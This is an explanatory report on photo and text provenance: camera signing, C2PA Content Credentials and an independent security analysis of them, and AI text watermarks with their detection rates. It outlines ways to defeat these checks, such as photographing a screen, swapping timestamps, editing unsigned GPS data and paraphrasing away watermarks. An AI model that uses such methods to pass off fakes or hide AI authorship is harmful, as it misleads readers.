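Suppose the resident generates a picture of a collapsed bridge, displays it on a good monitor and photographs the monitor in Reference mode. The sensor records the light that reaches it, the phone signs the data correctly and nobody changes the file afterwards, so the capture and integrity claims are both true. The picture is an authentic photograph of a monitor, but the caption falsely presents it as a photograph of a collapsed bridge.

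Apple's fraud score may not detect a photograph of a monitor. According to Gregory, the score tests whether the data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors, and such a photograph has them because an Apple sensor took it. A separate test could look for signs of a screen, such as a faint pixel grid. Specialist camera apps have used such tests for some time, but Gregory found no mention of one in Apple's technical paper.

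Depth data can help. A phone with two lenses sees each object from two slightly different positions, so the object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures. The size of this shift, in pixels, is

d = fB / z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and z is the distance to the object. Take a phone with f = 2,700 and lenses 2 cm apart. A monitor half a metre away produces a shift of 108 pixels, while a bridge 100 metres away produces a shift of about half a pixel. A phone that recorded and signed this data could easily expose a nearby monitor posing as a distant bridge. Sony's authentication service for news organisations uses depth information to look for flat screens in this way.

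Depth data is much less useful at long range. With the same phone, a giant display 50 metres away would produce a shift of about one pixel, only half a pixel more than the real bridge. Depth data also can't expose a scale model or a staged accident, because both have real depth.

Lens settings are a clue that is easier to obtain. If the camera focused at half a metre, it was not focusing on a bridge across a river. However, these settings come from outside the sensor, and the Secure Enclave's signature shows only that nobody changed them after signing. An attacker who controlled the software that reports them might be able to change them before they are signed.

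Many genuine photographs also show flat things close up, such as documents, paintings or a social media post that someone wants to preserve. A checking tool that rejected every flat scene would reject a lot of good evidence, so it should report the measurement ("flat surface, about 50 cm away") and let the viewer compare it with the caption.

Time limits can also help. Suppose the second token shows that the resident's photograph existed at 2:13 pm, and the first pictures from anyone else appeared at 2:40. If the resident's photograph matches the later ones in details such as which pillar broke and where a lorry stopped, the resident could hardly have copied or invented those details. The signature therefore makes the agreement between the pictures much stronger evidence that the bridge fell, although the signature itself still doesn't prove it.

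Each signed fake made by photographing a screen requires a supported phone and some care, and Apple can revoke all the pictures from that phone's sensor if it discovers the fraud. This should discourage people who want to post thousands of fakes, but it will do little to stop someone who needs only one convincing picture for an election or a lawsuit. The signature may make that picture more persuasive.

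### What "no AI" means for a phone photograph

Whether a signed photograph of the real bridge satisfies the no-AI claim depends on how much processing the claim allows, because modern phones use software trained on examples while they take a picture. Apple's press release describes a "new computational imaging pipeline" for the iPhone 18 Pro and a chip that accelerates both AI models and computational photography, which means using software to improve or combine what the sensor records. Choosing a "raw" format doesn't always avoid this processing. In a 2021 session for developers, Apple described its ProRAW format as combining standard raw information with computational photography.

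Learned processing can add things that the sensor did not record. In 2023 a Reddit user displayed a deliberately blurred picture of the moon on a monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's photo showed crisp detail that the blurred picture lacked. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and enhances it with a learned model. If the phone had signed the photo after processing, the signature would have been valid and the capture claim at least loosely true. The craters would still have come partly from the model, much as the extra pixels in Joshua Puloka's bar video came from enhancement software.

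"No AI" could mean at least three things for a photograph:

| Meaning | Ordinary phone photograph | What could support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited it with AI after capture | Often true | A complete signed history, or a matching reference image |
| No AI added or replaced objects or details | Usually true, but the moon picture fails | Comparison with a reference image |
| No learned software took part at any stage | Usually false on a recent phone | An inspection of all the software and hardware involved |

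The second meaning is probably closest to what most viewers want to know. Few people would feel deceived if a phone removed some noise from the bridge photograph, but many would if it added a crack. The line between these edits isn't always clear, though, because software that removes noise has to distinguish it from small cracks.

Reference Image comes closest to the strict meaning because it leaves out most of the usual processing. However, each point on the sensor measures only one of three colours, so demosaicing still has to estimate about two-thirds of the colour values in a full-resolution picture. Software can do this with a fixed formula or a neural network, so demosaicing may or may not involve AI. Experts who inspect Apple's developing software could determine which method it uses for this step. But even a reference image made without any learned processing shows AI-made content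 if the resident photographs an AI-generated picture on a monitor.

Lynch and Hanna avoid the no-AI claim and object to dividing media into "AI" and "not AI" because, if only synthetic media carry labels, people wrongly assume that everything unlabelled is free of AI. The Pixel 10 instead begins to divide media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. This suits a camera, which can provide proof of what it did but not of what every later editor did. However, the second group includes genuine photographs from older phones as well as fakes, so a lack of proof reveals almost nothing about whether an image is genuine.

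If the resident's reference image passes every check, a newspaper could safely write that an iPhone camera recorded it between 2:05 and 2:13 pm. The newspaper would need other evidence to name the place, such as recognisable buildings or a trustworthy location record, because Reference Image does not rely on location data. To report that the bridge fell, it would still need a witness, a second picture or a reporter at the river. It should not describe the photograph as "AI-free", because the signature does not establish that.

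## Signed histories attached to files

A phone's signature no longer matches a picture once a newspaper has cropped or brightened it. Content Credentials solve this by having each program that changes a file add its own signed record and keep the earlier ones, so a viewer can read how people made and edited the file.

### The parts of a manifest

The technical name for one of these records is a manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA dates to December 2025, defines these main parts:

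| Part | What it is | For the resident's photograph of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | One statement about the file | The phone model, the time or a small preview picture |
| Hard binding | An assertion that contains a hash of the file's bytes | The hash of this exact JPEG |
| Soft binding | An assertion that contains a fingerprint or identifies a watermark | A fingerprint that a resized copy would still roughly match |
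| Ingredient | An assertion that identifies an earlier file used to make this one | None, because the photograph is new |
| Claim | A list of the assertions, with a hash of each | The phone's list |
| Claim signature | The signer's digital signature on the claim | The signature from the phone's security chip |

The claim C contains the hashes H(a₁), …, H(aₙ) of the assertions a₁, …, aₙ, and the phone signs C with its private key to produce the signature s. If somebody changes the recorded time, that assertion no longer matches its hash in C, and updating the hash makes s invalid.

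The claim separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those it only passes on. For example, the signer only passes on a caption that the resident types into the camera app, so readers should not treat the caption as a statement by the phone's maker.

The signer is usually a product, not a person. C2PA keeps a trust list of the certification authorities it accepts. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, that list has covered certificates for hardware and software, and naming a person requires the CAWG extension. C2PA keeps another list for timestamp authorities, which are services that sign the current time. A validator, the program that checks a manifest, has to include both lists but can add others. It can also let users keep an "address book" of signers they know, which a newspaper could use to recognise a freelance photographer whose certificate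 comes from an unlisted authority.

The hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is usually inside the file and would have to contain its own hash. Software therefore leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash, and the standard allows it to leave out other bytes too, such as ordinary metadata.

A hard binding fails if a website resizes the picture, but a soft binding can still match the resized copy and help somebody find the original manifest in an online repository, if anyone stored it there. The standard forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one because an approximate match can't show that the file is unchanged.

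Content Credentials can cover plain text and live video as well as photographs. Version 2.3 lets software store a manifest inside text, using invisible characters, and lets broadcasters sign video in segments. The council could therefore sign both the text of its statement about the bridge and a picture.

### A photograph with a new sky

Suppose the resident photographs the bridge on a grey afternoon and crops the picture to remove a bystander. A magazine designer then replaces the sky with an AI-generated sunset, and the magazine publishes the result. If every tool supports C2PA, the file ends up with four manifests.

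| Step | Signer | What the signer adds | Digital source type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The phone | "Created", the phone model, the time, a preview and a hash of the full picture | digitalCapture |
| Crop | The photo editor | "Opened" the phone's file, "cropped" it, and a hash of the smaller picture | humanEdits |
| New sky | The AI editing tool | "Opened" the cropped file, "edited" it, the tool's name and a hash of the new picture | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |
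| Publication | The magazine's publishing system | "Opened" the edited file and "published" it | None needed |

The list of actions in each ordinary manifest must begin with "created" or "opened", so a validator can determine whether the signer started a new file or worked on an existing one. The magazine's system doesn't alter the image, so it can add an update manifest, which has no hash of its own and relies on the one the AI tool signed.

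The digital source type is the field that software reads to find out whether AI was involved. Its values come from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), three of the values cover generative AI:

- **trainedAlgorithmicMedia** means that a trained model created the whole item, such as a picture of a bridge that never existed.
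- **compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia** means that somebody used a generative model to alter or add to an existing item, such as the photograph with a new sky.
- **compositeSynthetic** means that the item combines several elements and at least one of them is generative AI, such as a poster made from a photograph and an AI-generated illustration.

These definitions can cause confusion. If the designer generates the sunset as a separate picture and then inserts it, the AI tool can record a "placed" action and mark it trainedAlgorithmicMedia. The value then describes only the sunset, so a website that searches the file for this value and displays "AI-generated" would mislabel a photograph of a real bridge.

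C2PA is not consistent about this either. One of its examples shows an AI tool enhancing an existing file and marks the enhancement trainedAlgorithmicMedia, although that value means media created entirely by a model. Another example, in which AI removes a tree from a picture, uses the composite value. Honest toolmakers who follow these examples could label similar edits differently.

An editing tool can avoid much of the confusion by recording which part of the picture it changed. If it changed a sky that fills the top 40% of the frame, it can describe a rectangle starting at the top left corner, with a width of 100% and a height of 40%. Percentages still work if somebody resizes the picture. A website could then shade the sky and leave the bridge unmarked. For video, the tool can also give a time range, such as seconds 32.5 to 47 for a face that AI replaced. However, C2PA lets tools leave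 the region out, because some can't record it precisely.

The AI tool can also attach a disclosure that names the model and describes how closely a person supervised it, and can include the designer's prompt. This information resembles the paradata Duranti recommends for archives. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

The finished file contains four manifests but only one version of the pixels. A validator can check the signatures from every step, but it can compare the picture only with the hash the AI tool signed. The phone's hash belongs to the uncropped original, which the magazine's readers don't have, so they have to trust that the photo editor checked the phone's manifest when it opened the file, as the standard requires, and recorded the crop accurately.

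The preview picture signed by the phone gives readers some independent evidence, because they can compare it with the published version and see the grey sky. But it also shows the bystander whom the resident cropped out. The photo editor can redact the preview, but then readers can no longer make the comparison.

### What a successful check establishes

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. "Valid" means the credential is intact and nobody has tampered with the content, but the signer might not be on C2PA's trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. Anyone can create a private key and certificate for themselves, so a credential that is only valid gives little evidence of who signed it.

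If the magazine's file passes as trusted, a reader has good grounds to conclude that the listed products signed these statements and that the protected bytes haven't changed since the AI tool computed its hash. This supports the integrity claim. It also supports the AI-processing claim for the sky, because that claim comes from the AI tool itself, whose maker has little reason to invent AI use. The capture claim depends on how well the phone protects its signing process, as the Nikon incident showed.

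According to its guiding principles, C2PA checks whether provenance data is correctly formed, linked to the file and free from tampering, but does not judge whether the data is "good" or "bad". Validation therefore does not show that the signed statements are true. C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that people can cryptographically verify as untampered, so a false statement counts as authentic if it is properly signed and unaltered. In the terms of diplomatics, this definition covers a document's integrity but not whether the document is what it purports to be.

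Validation doesn't show that the history is complete either. If the resident had used an AI program without C2PA support, that program would have added no record of what it did. Version 2.3 recommends that each list of actions include a statement of whether it covers everything the tool did. This is useful, but readers have to trust that statement too.

A history that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that no AI was used. The evidence is stronger if the history starts at a camera, every later tool marks its list of actions as complete, and hashes link each version to the next. Even then, the history may omit machine-learning processing inside the phone.

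### How the history differs from a custody log

A chain-of-custody log records everyone who held an item, even people who didn't change it, while a Content Credential records changes. If the cropped photograph spends a week on a stranger's computer before the designer receives it, the stranger won't appear in the history. This is less serious than it would be for a physical exhibit, because the hash shows whether anybody altered the file during that week.

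The larger difference is in how gaps appear. In the Somalia inquiry, the commissioners could tell that something was wrong with the military logs because serial numbers were missing. C2PA gives similar protection within a record that survives. The AI tool's manifest contains a hash of material from the previous manifest, so a validator reports an error if the previous one is missing. If a program redacts an assertion, the record still shows what kind of assertion it removed, and the program may not redact the list of actions or the hash of the content.

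But somebody can delete the entire record, leaving an ordinary picture with no sign that it ever had a signed history. C2PA states that its design offers no protection against this. A police exhibit without paperwork would look suspicious because officers are supposed to keep a log for every exhibit. Most people online have no such duty, and a file without credentials is normal.

If somebody opens the stripped picture in a C2PA editor and signs it again, the new manifest can list the picture as an ingredient of unknown provenance. A careful reader can then see where the surviving history begins, but not whether there was an earlier history or why it is missing.

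C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. This is sensible when credentials are invalid, although a harmless edit in an unsupported program can also invalidate them. The advice is too broad to help much when credentials are missing. Only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's certification programme by 14 May 2026, but other products can attach credentials without certification.

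### Proving an edit without showing the original

The magazine's readers have to trust the photo editor because they can't see the uncropped picture. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust by proving a statement such as "I have a picture P that this phone signed, and cropping P at these coordinates gives the picture Q in front of you."

The proof establishes two things together. The phone's signature is valid for H(P), and

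Q = f(P),

where f is the declared edit. Readers receive Q, the phone's public key, a description of f and the proof. They never receive P, so the bystander stays hidden. If the program had also erased a crack in the bridge, it could not produce a valid proof that it had only cropped the picture.

This protection requires much more computing than an ordinary signature. A 12-megapixel colour photograph contains about 36 million colour values, and the proof has to account for all of them even if the crop keeps only a small corner, because the phone hashed and signed the whole photograph. If the phone signed a compressed file, the proof has to cover the decompression as well. Checking a finished proof can be quick, so most of the computing falls to the person who edits the picture.

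The method suits simple edits with exact rules, such as cropping, resizing or blurring a face. For the magazine's picture, a proof could show that only the sky was new and the rest came from the phone, but not that a sunset took place or that the phone had photographed a real bridge rather than an image of one on a monitor.

### An independent security analysis

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. The team concluded that people should not yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

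The study examined version 2.2 of the specifications, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the certification programme. The team tested real files, including photographs from a Google Pixel 10, and carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and work out what an attacker could do even if everybody follows the rules.

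They used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA). *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) explains how CPSA works and applies it to a system for screening DNA orders. The user describes the participants' roles, the messages they exchange and the starting assumptions. CPSA then searches for every essentially different way the protocol could run while an attacker controls the network. If the search finishes, it has provably found them all. Ordinary testing can't give this assurance, because testers may not think of the case that fails.

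The researchers judged C2PA against five security goals. C2PA claims only the first two, but they argue that any trustworthy provenance system needs all five.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators can detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators can detect changes to the protected bytes | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers |
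| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid | The researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata | The researchers |

The study's main finding is that C2PA meets none of these goals. This seems to conflict with a notice for a February talk on version 2.2, in which Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that C2PA does make its statements tamper-evident. Their formal models had shown strong agreement between the signing device and the validator on the assertions.

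The two statements are compatible if the second allows for stolen or misused keys. As long as the signer's key is safe, an attacker can't change a signed assertion without detection. But if a validator accepts a key that its owner has already revoked, an attacker with that key can sign whatever they like. The researchers count this as a failure of all five goals. "Fails every goal" is best read as meaning that the surrounding system is unsafe, not that somebody has broken the signatures. Golaszewski and colleagues describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested".

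#### Timestamps

The formal analysis found that the signing device and the validator can have different timestamps for the same signature. The device first signs the claim, and a timestamp authority then signs a hash of that signature together with the time. The device's signature therefore doesn't cover the timestamp. Someone can replace the timestamp with another one, and the validator can't tell that the device never requested the replacement.

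Golaszewski and colleagues gave an image a new date and found that validators displayed it without indicating that it might not be the original. Certified validators may also accept conflicting timestamps for the same content, which could make a genuine picture look doubtful in court.

An honest timestamp authority signs the time at which it receives a request, so a replacement timestamp will be later than the original signature. A forger could therefore make a photograph from Monday appear to date from Thursday, but could not backdate a fake. A newspaper can still treat a trusted timestamp as evidence that the signed photograph existed by that time, but not as evidence that the resident took it then.

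The researchers suggest placing signed evidence of the time among the assertions, so that the device's own signature covers it. Apple's Reference Image similarly includes the latest time token in the negative.

#### Revocation

A validator has two main ways to learn that a certificate has been revoked. It can ask the certification authority about that one certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), or it can download a certificate revocation list (CRL), which lists all the certificates the authority has revoked. C2PA allows only OCSP and makes the online check optional. If a validator skips it, the standard treats this as information to report, not as a failure.

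C2PA gives practical reasons for these choices. An OCSP request can reveal which file somebody is checking, which is the risk to readers that WITNESS describes. CRLs can be large and slow to download. To avoid an online request, the signing program can attach the authority's answer when it signs, but that answer can't reflect a problem discovered months later, such as Nikon's.

Golaszewski and colleagues accept that privacy matters but argue that C2PA chose the wrong way to protect it. Downloading a whole CRL doesn't reveal which certificate someone is checking, so CRLs protect privacy better than OCSP does. Their argument is stronger for high-stakes uses. A newspaper can manage a large download, and accepting a forged photograph would harm it far more.

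#### Validators that disagree

The team gave the same files to several widely used validators. Some reported an image as valid while others reported it as invalid, and people using different tools could get conflicting answers about whether AI had generated it.

The researchers blame missing version information, overly permissive rules and a certification process that doesn't examine source code. The standard's permissive rules let a validator support only one version, ignore any construct it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. If a new AI tool describes its work in a way that an old validator doesn't recognise, the validator might therefore show a credential with no mention of AI.

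#### Unprotected parts of files

C2PA lets signers exclude some bytes from the hard binding, partly so that people can remove sensitive details such as their location without breaking the signature. Other people can also change those bytes without breaking it.

The researchers altered the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which had stored the GPS data in an excluded part of the file. ProofMode Verify, a certified validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. A forger could make the collapse in the bridge photograph appear to have happened in another city without altering the image or breaking the signature.

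The standard does offer a safer way to record a location: the phone can put it in an assertion that the signer vouches for, so that any later change breaks the signature. C2PA also recommends including ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, and asks validators to report any extra areas excluded from the hash. But a warning in a technical report does little good if the main screen shows signed and unsigned details side by side. Golaszewski and colleagues want signers to protect the whole file and use additional signatures to handle redactions.

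#### Expiry

A picture can also fail a check simply because time has passed. One image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and report that some signed media became unverifiable within months.

A validator can keep accepting a signature indefinitely if the signature has a trusted timestamp. Otherwise, the validator can't distinguish an old, legitimate signature from one made recently with a stolen, expired key, so it rejects both. C2PA recommends timestamps but doesn't require them.

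This is a serious problem for archives and public bodies. US rules require officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and some financial records have to last 25 months. An institution that adopts Content Credentials for such records needs timestamps from the start. An expired credential is not evidence of forgery, and a reader can still compare the file's hash with that of a copy in a trusted archive.

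#### Certification

The C2PA certification programme began in June 2025. C2PA calls it an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security, and says that products must demonstrate correctness before they appear on its public list. Golaszewski and colleagues, however, found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, involves no examination of a product's source code or how it works, and includes no defined security requirements for validators.

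Some of this disagreement may be due to timing, since the study examined an early version of the programme and C2PA wrote its description in July 2026. But certified validators gave contradictory answers and missed a revoked certificate, which is hard to reconcile with C2PA's description. Certification also can't fix flaws in the standard. The Pixel 10 in the study complied with the specification, even though its first version left important metadata out of the signed claim.

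### What C2PA has changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.3 lets a signing program state which version of the specification it used, which addresses one of the complaints about missing information. It also lets a program record which trust list it used to check an ingredient, and clarifies how validators should handle OCSP responses.

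These changes leave most of the problems in place. The version declaration is optional, and a validator may ignore it. Version 2.3 still makes the online revocation check optional, forbids signing programs from using CRLs and allows excluded areas. Its timestamps still sign the signature, which does not cover them.

Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, but the researchers say it addresses none of their concerns. The C2PA guidance from July still names 2.4 as the current version. Although it was published more than two months after the study, the guidance recommends the certification programme without mentioning the study or discussing the faults it found.

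The researchers still call C2PA a promising idea and hope that later versions will adopt their remaining recommendations, including mandatory revocation checks and independent security audits. Until then, a picture desk can reduce the risk by checking a file with more than one validator, looking up whether the signer's certificate has been revoked and ignoring any location the signer did not vouch for. Most readers won't do this for a picture in their feed. They see whatever a platform or browser displays, and a simple "verified" mark would hide the difference between a signed statement, an unsigned detail and a check the software skipped.

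## Watermarks and AI detectors

A signed record disappears when somebody takes a screenshot of a picture or copies text out of a file. A watermark often survives both, because it is part of the pixels, sound or words, but it carries much less information. A Content Credential can list every edit to a photograph, while a typical watermark indicates only that a particular company's AI probably processed the item.

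### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence many of these low-stakes choices.

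The easiest scheme to follow dates from 2023, when Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed favouring a changing list of words. If every token is a whole word, it works like this:

1. Before the model writes a word, software uses the key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the model chooses them more often. If only one word makes sense, the model still writes it, even if it is red.
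3. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words in a text.

If each list holds half the vocabulary, about half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance. For a text of T words, of which G are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count is above the chance level, in standard deviations. Suppose the council's statement about the bridge has 200 words and 130 of them are green. Chance would give about 100, so z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. Only about 1 unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high.

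Now suppose the council posts a 20-word warning with 13 green words. The share of green words is still 65%, but z = 3/√5 ≈ 1.3, and about 1 in 11 unmarked texts would score that high. Both odds use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough for so short a text. If the share of green words stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double z.

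### Tournament sampling

Raising the scores of green words slightly changes how often the model uses each word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this change. Google uses it in Gemini, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method as a tournament.

The software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's ordinary probabilities, and may draw the same word more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a pseudorandom number, called a g-value. In each round, it compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher g-value, until one word is left. More rounds make the mark stronger. The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

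A single round between two candidates is enough to show why this works. Suppose every g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a coin toss settles ties. The model gives "overcast" a probability of p and "grey" a probability of 1 − p. The software draws "overcast" twice with probability p², and then it must win. It draws one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and then each word wins half the time, averaged over all possible keys. The total chance that "overcast" wins is

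p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p,

which is what it would have been without a watermark.

The winner's g-value still tends to be high. When two different words compete, at least one has a g-value of 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner's average is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two draws differ half the time and the overall average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the draws differ only about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505. A detector would need a very long text to measure such a small excess.

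Many users feared that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Outsiders can't switch off Claude's watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. On 500 prose prompts, the watermark changed the output no more than a different random starting point did. On programming problems, one model did as well with the watermark as without it, while the other's share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

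### What a mark in Claude's text shows

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text detectable. The company says its key can only help estimate the likelihood that a text was "partly written by Claude." A positive result therefore supports a weak form of the AI-processing claim, that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

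How strong the mark is depends on how many words Claude was free to choose. Anthropic's explanations imply roughly the following:

| Text | Strength of the mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long prose from Claude | Strong | Many words had good alternatives |
| Very short answer from Claude | Too weak to rely on | There were few choices to count |
| Factual passage from Claude | Weaker | Often only one word is correct |
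| Code from Claude | Weaker | A different term could break the program |
| A person's text after Claude corrected the grammar | Little or none | The person chose nearly every word |
| A person's text in Claude's translation | Strong if long enough | Claude generated every word |
| Claude's text after somebody replaced every word | None | None of Claude's choices remain |

Anthropic's two documents describe proofreading differently. The August explainer emphasises that a proofread text contains very little for the watermark to attach to. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page Anthropic keeps up to date, lists proofreading among the uses whose output can carry a mark even though Claude may not be the original author.

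Both descriptions can be right, because "proofread" covers very different amounts of editing. Suppose Claude changes 40 words of a press officer's 1,000-word statement. In the two-list scheme, if 65% of the new words and half of the others are green, the detector counts 506 green words and z is only 0.4. If the press officer asks Claude to "clean up" the statement and it replaces 600 words, the count is 590 and z is 5.7. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams about cases like the second, where a press release that people drafted ends up with an AI signature.

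The mark does not identify the statement's author, which is still the council. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes formatting as another unclear case. If Claude regenerates sentences while restructuring a document, those sentences can carry the mark, but if it only adds headings or converts the file, there may be no new text to mark.

#### Missing marks

A missing watermark doesn't show whether AI was involved. The passage might be too short to carry a detectable mark, or somebody might have paraphrased it. Another company's model might have written it, and Anthropic's detector can't find marks made with other companies' keys.

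Not all of Claude's output is watermarked. In early December 2026, Anthropic's help page listed 19 models that support the text watermark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic added the watermark to the older models after their release, so their earlier output doesn't have it. On six of the models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, probably because this kind of watermark works by steering random choices.

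#### Who can check

Most readers can't test the council's statement. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and for some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Limiting access makes it harder for people to keep editing and retesting a text until the watermark disappears, but someone whose text is wrongly flagged may also be unable to repeat the test. Nemecek and colleagues object that Anthropic will calibrate the detector, choose who may use it and settle disputes about its results.

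Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's assurance that its watermark identifies no user. The published method adds no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and check which key matched a given text. Nobody has shown that Anthropic does this. Settling the question would require an independent audit of how the company manages its keys.

### How often detectors find the mark

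Few tests of text watermarks are recent enough to cover the systems now in use. Besides Nemecek and colleagues' study, the most useful figures are OpenAI's own for its textGrain watermark, which it applies to ChatGPT's text in the EU and lets business customers elsewhere turn on. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports some of the results. All the rates below assume a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

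| Watermark | Text | Share of marked texts found |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 400 tokens of prose | 56% to 59% |
| textGrain | 200 tokens about psychology | About 80% |
| textGrain | 400 tokens about psychology | About 95% |
| textGrain, standard strength | Spanish, the best of 24 EU languages | 69.0% |
| textGrain, standard strength | Romanian, the worst of 24 EU languages | 42.2% |

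In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words. The table doesn't show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text, because the tests used different models and subjects. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the g-values, although Google has published a trained one. OpenAI says that in its own comparison, textGrain found at least as many marked texts as SynthID-Text. It can also strengthen the mark in languages where detection is poor.

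Watermarks are much harder to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often their detector would score a random watermarked program higher than a random unmarked one. The result was 55% for one model and 57% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so they contained nothing to detect.

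Editing weakens the watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. Rijo reports that detection of textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The main reason is probably that textGrain, like SynthID-Text, uses the four preceding tokens to decide which tokens to favour. A token's score is reliable only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% (0.75⁵) keep a reliable score. With a scheme that used only one preceding token, about 56% (0.75²) would.

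OpenAI accepted another drawback to keep answers varied. In some schemes the key determines the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. With textGrain, the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model uses that set to pick a token at random each time. The sets average out to the model's original probabilities.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out what this costs after human editing. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark, and the chance that the model picks anything but its favourite token is about n^(−q). Larger values of p mean heavier editing, and larger values of q mean more predictable text. As texts get longer, the standard form of textGrain stays detectable only if

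p + q < 1/2,

while Gumbel-max, a scheme in which the key fully determines each token, stays detectable if

p + q/2 < 1/2.

If the text leaves plenty of choice (q = 0), the two conditions are the same. textGrain has an extra drawback when edited text is also predictable. These results apply to very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a particular essay or press release.

### When a 1% false positive rate is higher than 1%

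A company that promises a 1% false positive rate may wrongly flag far more than 1% of some people's writing. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text and three image watermarks with 1,000 random keys each and found two causes of this.

One cause is that many schemes guarantee the false positive rate only on average over all possible keys, while a company normally uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company with a bad key has a rate of 10%. In the two-list scheme, a key is bad if it favours common word pairs, because ordinary English then contains too many green words. On the worst set of texts, 14.7% of the two-list keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%, as did 4.5% of the keys for textGrain, which Dao and colleagues had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report.

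Some watermark detectors have an error rate that can't be calculated from the key, so a developer has to run the detector on a sample of unmarked text and choose a threshold that flags 1% of it. Dao and colleagues did this for SynthID-Text's trained detector with ordinary web pages, and the threshold worked well on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, the detector wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked programs with every key, and more than a third on average across keys. Thresholds also became less accurate as the web changed over the years.

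Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of this trained detector but can't confirm it. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has disclosed how its detector is calibrated. The result is therefore a reason for caution about Claude's detector, but it doesn't measure how that detector performs.

For schemes with calculable odds, a company can keep the overall risk below a target α by running the test at the much stricter level α²/4, which is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, when α is 1%. If the average false positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, then no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average over the limit. The council's 200-word statement, at about 1 in 90,000, would still pass this test. In the study, the stricter test lowered detection of the two-list mark only from 99.8% to 99.3% on long passages,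 but it missed more short ones. This method doesn't work for SynthID-Text's trained detector, which has no calculable odds.

### Removing marks, forging them and avoiding them

Research reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues suggests that sampling-based watermarks usually survive light editing, but that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens them. Translation normally removes them. In theory, somebody who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove any watermark that doesn't harm the text.

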